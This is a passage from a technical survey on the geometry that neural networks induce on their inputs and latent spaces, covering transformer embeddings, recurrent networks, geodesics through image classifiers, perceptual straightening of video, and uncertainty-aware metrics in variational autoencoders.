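where the gradients are with respect to the input. The informative directions, in the sense of this metric, are combinations of the gradients of the log-probabilities. The sum Σ_c p_c ∇log p_c is zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so C classes give at most C − 1 independent informative directions.

The choice between the Fisher and Euclidean metrics matters numerically when a classifier is confident. In a two-class model, the squared length of a step that changes the score by a fixed amount is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5 under the Fisher metric, and about 640 times smaller under the Euclidean metric. A computer has to treat eigenvalues below some cut-off as zero, so an informative direction is more likely to be counted as null under the Euclidean metric. This risk is greatest when the probability is close to 1, as it is for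 most correctly classified digits.

### An application to transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits its input into pieces, such as parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each piece as a vector called an embedding. Because embeddings can change continuously and text cannot, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, pulled the output metric back to the embeddings. They applied the method to a small image transformer trained on MNIST and to versions of BERT, a language model from 2018.

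They first used the metric to score how much each word matters to a prediction, taking the largest eigenvalue for its embedding. They compared these scores with human annotations from HateXplain, a collection of posts in which people have marked the words that make a post offensive or hateful. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.707 for the metric, 0.700 for an existing method called Relevancy and 0.583 for a method based on the transformer's attention weights. The metric's lead over the attention method is substantial, but its lead over Relevancy is not convincing. The similarity varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so even with all 1,924 test sentences, each average has a standard error of about 0.007, as large as the difference between the metric and Relevancy.

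Benfenati and colleagues also used SiMEC to generate alternative inputs. On digits, 1,000 steps took an average of 339 seconds, and all 1,000 images passed a test for enough variation in brightness to be useful. In the same time, trial-and-error perturbation produced up to 36,000 images, but only 19 on average passed, and most were nearly uniform in colour or pure noise. Passing is weak evidence that an image looks like a digit. For BERT, 1,000 steps took about two hours per sentence. Part of the running time goes to finding the eigenvectors of a matrix with one row and one column per input dimension. For a network with ten outputs, the informative directions can be found using the much smaller 10 × 10 matrix JJᵀ, and the null directions are those perpendicular to them.

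Turning embeddings back into words weakens the guarantee of a constant output. The altered embeddings must first be limited to realistic values and then matched to words, and either step can move them out of the equivalence class. Some sentences from SiMEC walks changed the predicted label, although the probability of the original label usually stayed higher than on SiMExp walks. The default step length, one divided by the square root of the largest eigenvalue, is also large. In the two-input example, a first step of this length would raise the output from 1.5 to 1.625.

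### Continuous inputs and discrete answers

A null direction in pixel space or embedding space usually has no simple description. Brandon and colleagues avoided this difficulty by designing tasks whose inputs depend on two known angles, θ₁ and θ₂, so the metric is a 2×2 matrix. Its diagonal entries give the squared stretch for each angle, and its off-diagonal entry is the inner product of the changes in activation produced by changing each angle. If that entry is zero, the two changes are perpendicular.

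In the AND task, the linear network that keeps only sin θ₁ + sin θ₂ has a metric proportional to

[cos²θ₁, cos θ₁ cos θ₂; cos θ₁ cos θ₂, cos²θ₂],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The determinant is zero everywhere, and the null direction is (cos θ₂, −cos θ₁). If both angles are 45 degrees, for example, raising one slightly and lowering the other by the same amount does not change the activations, because the sum of the sines stays the same. Before training, a wide random layer gives both angles the same stretch everywhere and no null direction. Training adds the task-specific part of the metric, which grows along an S-shaped curve until it dominates.

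A linear network can only approximate AND, whereas the nonlinear networks mostly sorted each angle into a category in the hidden layer and combined the categories later. To test whether this separation needs several layers, Brandon and colleagues compared networks with one and two hidden layers on XOR. They performed about equally well. In the deeper network, the first hidden layer stretched the input surface only where an angle changed category. The shallower network's hidden layer had a more complicated pattern, in which sensitivity to one angle rose and fell across the other angle's category boundaries. The deeper network therefore separated categorization from logic, but a network can solve the task without doing so.

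### Networks whose features change and networks whose features barely change

In Brandon and colleagues' test with withheld inputs, only the networks with small initial weights generalized. Researchers call the large feature changes in such networks rich learning, as opposed to lazy learning. The hidden layers of rich and lazy networks also differed in their geometry:

| | Rich learning | Lazy learning |
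|---|---|---|
| Metric | stretching concentrated at category boundaries | large and irregular everywhere |
| Dimensions occupied by the activations | few | many |
| Intrinsic curvature | peaks at the class centres | mostly flat, with small random peaks |
| Withheld part of the inputs | correct | incorrect |

The null directions help explain the last row. When the category boundaries are at 0 and π, the rich network learns to ignore the cosine of each angle. The angles θ and π − θ have the same sine, so they produce the same activations, and after training on one half of a category the network classifies the other half correctly. The lazy network projects all four input numbers into its hidden layer at random and has no such symmetry. The result depends on the task's design, which makes the ignored coordinate irrelevant. A network that discarded a coordinate it needed later would generalize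 worse.

Noise tests support the same explanation. When Brandon and colleagues added noise to the angles, rich and lazy networks were equally robust, because both had learned nearly the same function of the angles. When they embedded the inputs in a higher-dimensional space and added noise in every direction, the rich networks were more robust, and their advantage grew with the number of dimensions. Most of that noise pointed away from the input surface, in directions that the rich networks had learned to suppress.

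The curvature results need more caution. Brandon and colleagues explain the peaks with a formula that has cos⁴θ₁ cos⁴θ₂ in the denominator, which is zero at the class centres. But if the network ignored the cosines completely, its activations would depend smoothly on the two sines alone and form an ordinary patch of surface with finite curvature, so the numerator would also go to zero. The sharp peaks must therefore come either from the small cosine weights that remain after training, which turn the edge of the patch into a tight fold, or from numerical error where the determinant is nearly zero. With more noise in the angles during training, the curvature at the class centres fell and eventually became negative.

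### Recurrent networks, where the metric changes over time

A recurrent neural network (RNN) receives input over time and feeds its activations back into itself. Its output depends on this stored state as well as on the current input, so its equivalence classes change from moment to moment, as Benfenati and Marta point out. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) shows how to track the metric as the network runs.

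The method treats the whole input signal as one point. If m numbers specify the signal, the states that the network can reach over time form a surface of at most m + 1 dimensions, one for each number and one for time. The simplest case is a single unit with a constant input κ that starts at zero and follows ẋ = −x + κ. Its state is x = κ(1 − e⁻ᵗ), so the squared stretch for changes in κ is (1 − e⁻ᵗ)². This is 0 at the start, 0.40 at t = 1 and 0.99 at t = 5. As the unit becomes more sensitive to its input, the squared speed of its state, κ²e⁻²ᵗ, falls towards zero. For a full network, the sensitivity of the state to each number follows its own differential equation, which a computer solves alongside the network's own equations.

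In the first main task, the network received two noisy signals and a cue indicating which was relevant. At the end it had to report whether the relevant signal was positive or negative. Early in the trial, the metric was about equally sensitive to both signals and to time. By the end, the entry for time was close to zero because the network had settled, and the entry for the irrelevant signal had shrunk considerably. Two of the three eigenvalues had decayed towards zero, so only the relevant signal still made a substantial difference, and the stretching along it was greatest near the decision boundary. When the cue changed, the direction that shrank changed with it, so the same network can register or ignore the same signal depending on context.

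The second task tested memory. The network received two angles one after the other, waited for a variable delay and then had to output them in the same order. As the angles arrived, the network's possible states formed a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface that two angles describe, which stayed stable during the delay. During recall, the network compressed the angle it was not producing. It could not fully compress the second angle while producing the first, because it still had to output the second. With more items to remember, the torus had one dimension for each, and the network again compressed the items it was not producing.

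The first task included random noise, and Pellegrino and Chadwick computed each metric for one fixed sample of it. They did not determine how much the geometry varies between samples. They also note that networks with different connections can have the same metric, so one cannot infer from the metric which mechanism produced it.

### Which findings need known task variables

The null directions of an image classifier can be computed from its Jacobian alone, without knowing which features of the image matter. The same is true of SiMEC walks, although a person still has to look at the resulting images to describe what changed. For the results on angles and signals, Brandon and colleagues and Pellegrino and Chadwick also had to know the surface on which the inputs lie, so that they could restrict the metric to realistic inputs. Given that surface, the number of null directions, the length of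 a path and the intrinsic curvature do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

The individual entries of the metric do depend on the labels. Measuring θ₁ in degrees instead of radians makes its diagonal entry about 3,300 times smaller without changing the network, so two variables need comparable units before their stretch can be compared. Replacing the two angles with their sum and difference would mix the entries, and the separate category boundaries would no longer line up with the coordinates. The researchers chose in advance the variables used to describe the division into categories followed by logic, the compression of the irrelevant signal and the selective recall of one angle. Nobody has a complete list of such variables for photographs and ordinary text, and Brandon and colleagues leave the extension to real-world data to future work.

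## Shortest paths between images through a recognition network

Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, tested the geometry of an image classifier by changing photographs in known ways, for example by shifting them a few pixels sideways. They took a photograph and a shifted copy, and computed the sequence of images between them that follows the shortest path through the network's activation space. If the network turns a gradual shift into a straight path, this sequence shows the photograph sliding sideways. Otherwise, the shortest path runs through other images, which show where the network fails.

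Straight paths would make recognition easier. If changes of position or size move the activations along only a few fixed directions, a linear classifier can ignore those directions and still separate cups from glasses.

### A moving dot

An image of three pixels is enough to show what the method detects. Let a bright dot move one pixel to the right in each frame:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1).

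Each step has length √2 in pixel space, so the path is 2.83 long. The shortest path under Euclidean pixel distance is the straight line between the first and last frames, which is only 1.41 long. Along this line, the dot in the first frame fades out while the dot in the last frame fades in, and the midpoint (0.5, 0, 0.5) is an image with two half-bright dots.

Suppose a feature map outputs only the average position of the light, with the pixels numbered 0, 1 and 2. The output is 0, 1, 2 for both the moving dot and the fade, so the two paths are equally short. A suitable feature map would discard more information than the raw pixels do, but less than this map does.

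A second output can measure how spread out the light is by adding up each pixel's brightness times its squared distance from the average position. It is 0 for a single dot and 1 for the double exposure. The moving dot goes straight from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0), a path of length 2. The fade passes through (1, 1) instead, and its path has length 2.83. The movement is now the only shortest three-frame sequence.

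### Computing the sequence

For a sequence of images x₀, …, x_N with fixed ends, Hénaff and Simoncelli minimize

E_f = Σₙ ‖f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)‖²,

a discrete version of the curve energy. They used N = 10, so there are nine images to find. Many sequences can share the lowest value, because a feature map usually sends many different images to the same activations. From these, they choose the sequence with the lowest pixel energy,

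E_pixel = Σₙ ‖xₙ − xₙ₋₁‖².

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with the fade, which has the lowest pixel energy of all.
2. Adjust the nine images by gradient descent, for 10,000 iterations, to minimize E_f.
3. Find the direction that lowers E_pixel most steeply, remove the part of it that lies along the gradient of E_f, and take a small step. Then minimize E_f again, and repeat until the images stop changing.

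The tie-breaking rule favours fades. For example, it would choose the double exposure for the map that records only average position. A smooth movement therefore appears only if the activations require it, so finding one is informative. Not finding one is harder to interpret, because the search starts from a fade and could get stuck near it.

Images form a curved surface in activation space, so the shortest path between two images usually cannot follow the straight line between them exactly. Hénaff and Simoncelli argue that their test does not depend on the units of the activations, because an invertible linear change of activation space leaves geodesics unchanged. This holds when some sequence of images follows the straight line. Otherwise, rescaling one activation can change which sequence is shortest, as reweighting the third coordinate did on the trough.

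### A flaw in the pooling

They tested VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier that performed very well at the time. They took its activations after the third pooling stage and tried a shift of 8 pixels, a rotation of 4 degrees and an enlargement of 10 percent. Smaller changes would be too easy for any network, and much larger ones would be too hard.

VGG-16 failed on all three. The middle images looked like double exposures, and edges jumped when they should have moved smoothly.

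Hénaff and Simoncelli traced the failure to max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block and so halves the resolution in both directions. In one dimension, with blocks of two, a dot that moves steadily through four positions gives the outputs (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1), which change only once, halfway through. Engineers avoid such errors, called aliasing, by blurring a signal before discarding samples. Hénaff and Simoncelli therefore replaced max pooling with L₂ pooling, which squares the activations, takes a weighted average over overlapping 6 × 6 windows and then takes the square root.

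With the new pooling, the shortest sequences came close to the true shift, rotation and enlargement, and most of the artifacts disappeared. Hénaff and Simoncelli suggested that retraining the network with L₂ pooling could improve its recognition, but did not test this.

Deeper layers also respond to larger areas of the image, which alone might explain why they handle a shift well. To test this, Hénaff and Simoncelli compared the first three pooling stages after widening the windows of the first two, to 36 × 36 and 18 × 18 pixels, so that all three stages responded to areas of similar size. The shortest sequence still improved with depth.

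They also computed a path between two frames of the film *Melancholia* in which the camera pans across a room. The path followed most of the real motion, but the woven back of a chair slid the wrong way. The weave had moved by more than half the width of one repeat of its pattern, so the backward movement was shorter.

All these judgements came from looking at a handful of image sequences. Hénaff (2018), in *Testing a mechanism for temporal prediction in perceptual, neural, and machine representations*, measured the perceived length of sequences between one photograph and its shifted copy. Three observers tried to tell apart images from the same sequence, and their success rate gave the perceived size of each step. By this measure, the true shift was the shortest sequence. The fade and the path from the original VGG-16 were much longer and had uneven steps, while L₂ pooling gave a shorter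 and more regular path. These results agree with the earlier judgements, although one photograph is a very small sample.

### The curvature of a path of frames

One can also reverse the test by taking a real video and measuring how straight its path through activation space is. If xₜ is the list of pixels or activations for frame t, the step to that frame is vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and the curvature there is the angle between neighbouring steps:

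cₜ = arccos( vₜ·vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) ).

The curvature of the whole clip is the average of these angles. If it is zero, the path is straight and therefore the shortest.

For the moving dot in pixel space, the two steps are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Their inner product is −1 and each has length √2, so the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5 and the curvature is 120 degrees. The fade has a curvature of 0. Under the map that records position and spread, the movement becomes straight and the fade turns by 90 degrees.

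This differs from intrinsic curvature, which a single path does not have. The angle also depends on the frame rate. If the frames lie 10 degrees apart on a circle, each turn is 10 degrees, and doubling the frame rate halves each turn to 5 degrees, although the circle stays the same.

A low average angle does not guarantee a nearly shortest path either. Ten equal steps that each turn 10 degrees in the same direction make a path 14 percent longer than the straight line between its ends. If the turns alternate between left and right, the path is only 0.4 percent longer.

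### Human and monkey vision

Perceptual straightening is the hypothesis that the visual system turns natural video into straighter paths, which would make the next moment easier to predict. Hénaff, Robbe Goris and Simoncelli tested it on people in experiments published in 2019. They used 12 clips of 11 frames each, most lasting a fraction of a second. In each trial an observer saw three images, the second identical to the first or the third, and said which one differed from the other two.

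The success rate for a pair of frames gives a perceptual distance between them, and the distances among three successive frames determine the angle at which the path turns. If neighbouring frames are 1 unit apart and the outer two are 2 units apart, the path is straight. If the outer two are also 1 unit apart, the three frames form an equilateral triangle and the path turns by 120 degrees, as it does for the dot in pixel space.

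Natural clips were straighter in perception than in pixel space, by a median of 23 degrees. For simulated observers who kept the pixel curvature, the method estimated a 4-degree increase in curvature, so it did not produce the straightening. Fades between the first and last frames, which are straight in pixel space, were 53 degrees more curved in perception, though estimation error accounts for about 29 of those degrees.

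Recordings from monkeys also show straightening for natural clips, although the size of the effect varies a great deal between studies. *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* (Hénaff, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports a median curvature change of −9.9 degrees for natural clips and +24.4 degrees for fades in anaesthetized macaques. *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories* (Nguyen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports changes of −2.7 degrees in the primary visual cortex and −10.5 degrees in the next area in two awake macaques, so straightening seems to build up over several stages. The same paper's new measurements in people gave −40 to −59 degrees, depending on where in the visual field the clips appeared.

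Hénaff's thesis connects these measurements to the synthesized paths. He computed shortest sequences for a two-stage model of early vision and measured how curved people perceived them to be. Compared with pixel space, the perceived curvature changed as follows:

| Sequence | Change in curvature |
|---|---|
| Shortest path in pixel space (a fade) | +41° |
| Shortest path for the model's first stage | +27° |
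| Shortest path for both stages | −7° |
| Natural video | −28° |

The more of early vision the model included, the closer its shortest paths came to natural video in human perception.

### Do trained networks straighten video?

AlexNet, VGG and the other ordinary image classifiers in the 2019 experiments did not straighten the natural clips. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues tested a much wider range of networks on the same twelve clips in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2023). Standard convolutional classifiers and image transformers made the clips more curved than they were in pixel space.

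Adversarial training lowered the curvature of the clips' paths through classifiers, in most cases to below their curvature in pixel space. It had little effect on networks that label every pixel of an image, all of which made the paths more curved than in pixel space. Harrington and colleagues explain that the output of such a network has to follow the motion in the image, so a straight path would not help.

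They also tested classifiers that blur their activations before discarding samples, which reduces the aliasing that Hénaff and Simoncelli had found. In a ResNet-50, blurring lowered the curvature only slightly and left it above the curvature of the pixels. The two results are compatible because Hénaff and Simoncelli tested small, simple changes at an intermediate layer, while this test used natural clips and the layer just before the class scores. But better pooling is evidently not enough to straighten natural video all the way through a classifier.

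In *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, Toosi and Issa (2023) found that ResNet-50 networks also straightened the clips when trained on images with random noise instead of adversarial changes. They then took points on the straight line between the activations for a clip's first and last frames and searched for images that produce those activations. The images from the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks resembled the real intermediate frames more closely than those from the standard network, which were blurry.

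The networks with straighter paths were worse classifiers. The standard ResNet-50 recognized 75 percent of unaltered images, one of the adversarially trained networks 59 percent, and the noise-trained networks between 11 and 39 percent. Accurate recognition therefore does not require straight paths, at least for still images.

Twelve short clips are a small sample for comparing networks. Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen (2026) used more than 1,000 videos in *Straightening of natural videos through local temporal integration* and again found no straightening in standard image models. They did find it in the late layers of convolutional networks trained on video, which combine neighbouring frames, but not in video transformers.

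### Straightness as a training goal and as a signal

Networks can also be trained directly to straighten the paths that videos trace through their activations. *Learning predictive neural representations by straightening natural videos* (Niu, Savin and Simoncelli, 2023) did this, but needed a second term in the objective to prevent trivial solutions, such as giving every frame the same activations.

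*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar penalty, one minus the cosine of the turning angle, to a model that plans actions. The planner compares possible futures by their straight-line distance from the goal in activation space. This distance can be misleading in a maze, where two places on either side of a wall may look alike but be many moves apart. Training with the penalty made straight-line distance match the number of moves more closely. Success rates rose by 20 to 60 percent when the planner fixed all its actions in advance, and by 20 to 30 percent when it could replan along the way. Wang and colleagues also proved that, for models with linear dynamics, straightening makes the planner's search easier.

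Curvature can help distinguish kinds of video even in networks that do not straighten video relative to its pixels. The detector ReStraV used the curvature of paths through DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, to tell AI-generated video from real footage. Later, *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) compared physically possible videos with matched impossible ones, such as a ball passing through a wall. The impossible videos had higher average curvature at every layer of four image encoders, none of which had been trained on video. The difference was modest, at 0.22 to 0.58 standard deviations.

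The full method of Internò and colleagues picked out the impossible video in 98.3 percent of cases on one benchmark and 93.3 percent on another. It combined the four encoders and relied on how much the path's turning angle and step length varied and how abruptly the steps changed, rather than on the path's average curvature. They treat the link as statistical and do not conclude that the encoders represent physical laws.

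## Variational autoencoders: distances that account for uncertainty

A plot of latent codes can place images of different classes side by side. *Latent Space Oddity*, by Arvanitidis and colleagues, opens with an example from a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on MNIST images of 0 and 1. The example has three latent codes, A and B from one digit and C from the other. On the plot, B and C are close together on opposite sides of the border between the digits, and A is far from both. In the geometry that the decoder induces, A and B are closer to each other than either is to C.

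The plot is misleading partly because training pulls all codes towards the same bell-shaped prior. This packs the two digits together, so the decoder's output has to change a great deal across the narrow strip between them. A metric computed from the decoder can reveal this change, but a VAE's decoder adds random noise to its output, so the induced metric is random too.

### The average metric of a random decoder

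The decoder produces a data point by the rule

x = μ(z) + σ(z) ⊙ ε,

where z is the code, μ(z) lists the means of the outputs, σ(z) lists their standard deviations, and ε is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If we hold ε fixed while the code moves, x is an ordinary function of z with the Jacobian

J = J_μ + diag(ε) J_σ,

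where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of μ and σ. Multiplying out JᵀJ gives one term from the mean, one term that contains the squares of the random numbers, and cross terms that contain each random number once. The cross terms average to zero and the squares average to 1, so the expected metric is

E[G] = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ.

Suppose a decoder has one latent variable and one output, and that per unit of the latent variable, the output's mean rises by 3 and its standard deviation by 4. Then J = 3 + 4ε, and J² = 9 + 24ε + 16ε². Because ε has mean 0 and variance 1, J² averages 25. The expected metric therefore stretches a small latent step by a factor of 5, compared with 3 if only the mean is counted.

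Holding ε fixed is a simplification, because a VAE draws new noise for every data point. If each of 784 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.1, two images drawn from the same code are typically about 4 apart, and bringing two codes closer together cannot reduce that distance. Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, therefore questions whether the random surface is smooth enough to have a metric at all. He prefers to derive the same formula from the map

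z ↦ (μ(z), σ(z)),

which stacks the two lists. This map has no randomness, and its induced metric is exactly J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ. A step is then long if it changes either the decoder's average output or the decoder's uncertainty.

### Why shortest paths go around a gap

Suppose that the codes of a data set lie on a circle of radius 1 in latent space. The decoder's mean is a smooth function that also interpolates across the empty interior, and we assume that it preserves distances both on the circle and inside it. Between opposite points, the path along the circle has length π ≈ 3.14 and the straight line through the centre has length 2, so if the metric depends only on the mean, the shortest path leaves the data.

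Let the data have 1,000 dimensions, and let the standard deviation of every output rise steadily from the circle to the centre, by h in total. The expected metric becomes

E[G] = I + 1000h² uuᵀ,

where u is the unit vector that points towards the centre. This is the geometry of a cone, which unrolls into a flat sheet, so the shortest paths have an exact formula.

| Rise in spread, h | Length straight across | Length of shortest path | Its smallest distance from the centre |
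|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 3.22 | 2.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 6.63 | 3.03 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 12.81 | 3.11 | 0.97 |

A small rise in each output is enough to keep the shortest path close to the data, because 1,000 outputs contribute to the path's length. The path already stays close at h = 0.1.

The second term of the metric is large where the decoder's standard deviation σ changes, although Arvanitidis and colleagues describe it as large wherever the variance is large. Where σ is high but constant, J_σ is zero and the term vanishes. The term therefore adds length to a path as it enters and leaves an uncertain region, which fits their description of the term as a "wall" around the data.

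### Uncertain surfaces in high dimensions

The expected metric goes back to Tosi, Hauberg and colleagues (2014), in *Metrics for Probabilistic Geometries*, who used a Gaussian process as the decoder. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over smooth functions. After fitting, the likely functions agree near the training codes and differ more and more with distance from them. The derivatives at a code are normally distributed with a covariance matrix Σ, and for p outputs the expected metric is

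E[G] = E[J]ᵀE[J] + pΣ.

With a Gaussian kernel, Σ approaches a fixed positive multiple of the identity matrix far from the data, so every step there adds length. In a VAE, only changes in σ add length in such regions.

Tosi and colleagues tested the metric on data that form loops, such as photographs of a rubber duck taken every 5 degrees on a turntable. The codes also formed a loop, and the shortest paths followed it. The team decoded 50 points along each path and measured the distance from each decoded image to the nearest training image. Along the shortest path, these distances were about as large as the model's average error on its training images. Along the straight latent line, they were much larger except near the ends.

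A recording of a person doing jumping jacks provided a better check, because the person's forearm should stay the same length and nothing in the model enforces this. The forearm stayed close to its true length along the shortest path but changed length drastically along the straight line.

Working with the average metric becomes less risky as the data dimension grows, provided that the latent space stays small by comparison, because the metric then varies less between draws of the noise, relative to its average. Each entry of G is a sum over all outputs, and independent deviations mostly cancel in a long sum. For example, suppose that only the standard deviation changes along a step, by the same amount in each of D outputs. The squared length of the step then has a relative standard deviation of √(2/D), which is 100 percent for two outputs and 5 percent for 784 pixels.

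The average of a squared length is larger than the square of the average length, so it matters which one is averaged. Minimizing the expected energy favours paths that are short on average and vary little in length. In *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry*, Pouplin, Eklund and colleagues (2022) instead measured paths by their expected length. No matrix G reproduces this measure, which is a Finsler metric, a more general kind in which the steps of length 1 need not form an ellipse. They proved that the relative difference between this metric and the expected metric shrinks in proportion to 1/D. In the example where only the standard deviation changes, the expected length of a step is 11 percent below its length under E[G] when there are two outputs, and 0.03 percent below when there are 784.

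### Making the spread grow away from the data

Shortest paths avoid gaps in the data only if σ rises there, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect this, because the decoder learns σ only at the codes of training data. When Arvanitidis and colleagues plotted the standard deviation of an ordinary network, it was high in some empty regions and low in others. They also found that many public VAE implementations fixed the variance at 1 everywhere, which removes the second term of the metric. Hauberg compares the problem to measuring the temperature precisely at the two poles and smoothly interpolating the uncertainty between them, which would imply equally precise knowledge of the temperature at the equator.

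Arvanitidis and colleagues solved this with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which computes a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps. They use it to model the precision, 1/σ². For each output,

1/σ²(z) = Σₖ wₖ exp(−λₖ‖z − cₖ‖²) + ζ,

where the weights wₖ are positive and ζ is a small positive constant. Far from all the centres cₖ the bumps vanish, so the precision falls to ζ and σ rises to its ceiling of 1/√ζ. The training has four steps:

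1. Train the encoder and the decoder's mean as usual, with σ held fixed.
2. Encode the training data and group the codes with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of K centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points. These centres become the cₖ.
3. Set λₖ = 1/(2a²rₖ²), where rₖ is the average distance of a group's codes from their centre and a is a number chosen by hand.
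4. Fit the weights to the training data.

How fast σ grows away from a centre depends strongly on a. With a single centre, and ignoring ζ, σ at a distance of 4rₖ is 2.7 times its value at the centre if a = 2, but 55 times if a = 1. Arvanitidis and colleagues used a = 2 with 64 centres in their main experiments.

In a separate test, they trained one encoder and one mean function on images of 0 and 1, then combined them with either an ordinary variance network or an RBF network with a = 1 and 32 centres. The average log-likelihood of unseen images was −68.25 with the ordinary network and −50.34 with the RBF network, so the RBF network models the variance considerably better for digits like those in the training set. But such digits lie near the training data, so the score is a weak test of how large σ should be in the gaps, where its value determines the route of a shortest path.

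### Clustering, interpolation and sampling

For the clustering test, Arvanitidis and colleagues trained one VAE on each of three sets of MNIST digits, with 1,000 images per digit. They split each set into ten parts and applied k-means with straight-line distances between codes, then again with geodesic distances. The F-measure scores how well the clusters match the digit classes, with 100 percent for a perfect match.

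| Digits | Straight-line distance | Geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% (±0.9) | 94.3% (±1.1) |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% (±0.9) | 89.5% (±1.6) |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% (±1.0) | 81.1% (±2.5) |

The improvement is large in every set, and neither the VAE nor the metric uses the labels, so the result is evidence that the geodesic distances separate the digits better. The margins describe the variation between parts of a set that share the same VAE, but not the variation between training runs. The comparison also does not test the two terms of the metric separately, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the decoder's mean and how much from the RBF network.

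The other results are mainly visual. When Arvanitidis and colleagues decoded a straight latent line between a 0 and a 1, the image changed abruptly from one digit to the other. Along the geodesic it changed more smoothly, and a convolutional VAE trained on video frames gave a similar result. Some of this smoothness comes from the geodesic's constant speed under the metric, whereas equal latent steps along a straight line produce large changes wherever the decoder stretches the latent space strongly. Spacing the points on the straight line differently would remove some of the abruptness without changing the path.

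To generate new images, they fitted a mixture of two locally adaptive normal distributions (LANDs) to the codes of 0s and 1s. The density of a LAND falls with the square of the geodesic distance from its centre, where an ordinary normal distribution uses straight-line distance. The two LANDs matched the two digits, while a mixture of two ordinary normal distributions did not. They drew 40 codes from each component and decoded them without leaving out poor samples. The LAND samples were of high quality, but several from the ordinary mixture were blurry because their codes lay where the decoder had no training data.

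Finally, they compared a geometric random walk with an ordinary one in the latent space of the video model. The geometric walk divides each step's movement in every direction by the metric's stretch in that direction, so its steps become very small where σ rises steeply. It stayed near the data for thousands of steps, while the ordinary walk drifted away from it. Programmers usually prevent this drift by confining the walk to a box.

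### How much of the geometry comes from the variance model

One objection is that this argument is circular. Arvanitidis and colleagues wanted paths to stay near the data, so they chose a model whose variance rises away from the data, which produced such paths. The random walk is the clearest case, because the RBF network produces the high variance that confines it. The clustering result is less circular, because the construction doesn't guarantee that the gaps between codes coincide with the borders between digits.

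The RBF network makes distances depend again on the arbitrary labelling of the codes, which the induced metric was meant to prevent. It computes the decoder's uncertainty from ‖z − cₖ‖, a straight-line distance in latent space. If the codes were relabelled before the RBF network was fitted, σ would take different values in the gaps, and the geodesics could change.

Hauberg replies that leaving out the uncertainty is also an assumption, and a worse one. A decoder without uncertainty gives the correct metric where data are plentiful, but its behaviour elsewhere depends on how it extrapolates. If its output settles to a constant, the metric falls to zero, and a path across the empty region has zero length. Hauberg calls such regions "teleports". If its output continues in a straight line, the empty region is flat, and shortest paths cut across it. To keep paths on the data, the metric must be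 large where data are missing, so a decoder without uncertainty must change rapidly there. This conflicts with the preference for smooth functions that makes training stable. An estimate of uncertainty avoids the problem because it can lengthen paths through a gap while the decoder's mean stays smooth.

He tested this on 200 points from a circle, which he bent, embedded in 1,000 dimensions and added noise to. All models received the same latent codes, which lay close to a circle, so the correct shortest paths were arcs. The table gives the average Hausdorff distance between the estimated and correct paths. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a point on either path to the other path.

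| Model | Error of the path |
|---|---|
| Kernel regression without uncertainty | 5.44 |
| Autoencoder without uncertainty | 2.83 |
| VAE with an ordinary variance network | 2.83 |
| Gaussian process | 0.86 |
| VAE with an RBF variance network | 0.79 |

The ordinary VAE did no better than the autoencoder, so a variance helps only if it rises in the hole. The choice of model affected the lengths of the paths less than their routes. For all three neural models, the lengths of the estimated and correct paths, both measured with the model's own metric, had a correlation of 0.97 or 0.98, even though two of the models gave almost straight paths.

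The circle test supports Hauberg's argument that a smooth decoder hides holes in the data. But the hole in that test was known to be real, while a gap between the codes of two digits might only mean that the training set lacks some unusual handwriting. Hauberg accepts that the geometry is reliable only where the data are dense enough, and he calls the RBF network a heuristic. When he compared two reasonable ways of averaging the magnification factor, they gave practically the same picture with the Gaussian process. With the RBF network they differed clearly and both looked somewhat arbitrary, and he takes this as a sign that the network does not fit the data very well. The Gaussian process is arguably more objective because its uncertainty in the gaps follows from a kernel whose parameters are fitted to the data, although someone still has to choose the type of kernel.

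Part of the disagreement is about what a distance should describe. The term J_μᵀJ_μ correctly describes the surface formed by the decoder's average outputs, including any part that spans a hole in the data, so it suits questions about the network. Adding J_σᵀJ_σ helps answer questions about the data, provided σ is reliable. This distinction affects how to interpret the nearly straight geodesics that Shao and colleagues found using the mean alone. Hauberg attributes their straightness to the missing uncertainty.

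### Decoders that output other distributions

The formula for the expected metric assumes the output is a mean plus scaled noise, which does not work for letters or categories. In *Pulling back information geometry*, Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore use the metric JᵀFJ, where J is the Jacobian of the map from codes to the parameters of the output distribution and F is that distribution's Fisher information matrix.

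They do not need to compute J or F to find a shortest path. For neighbouring distributions, the squared Fisher length of a step is approximately twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so a path cut into N steps has the energy

E ≈ 2N Σₙ KL(pₙ, pₙ₊₁),

where pₙ is the decoder's distribution at the n-th point. They describe the path by a smooth curve with adjustable parameters and reduce this sum by gradient descent. The same program works for any decoder whose KL divergence can be differentiated, and random samples can provide an estimate if no formula exists.

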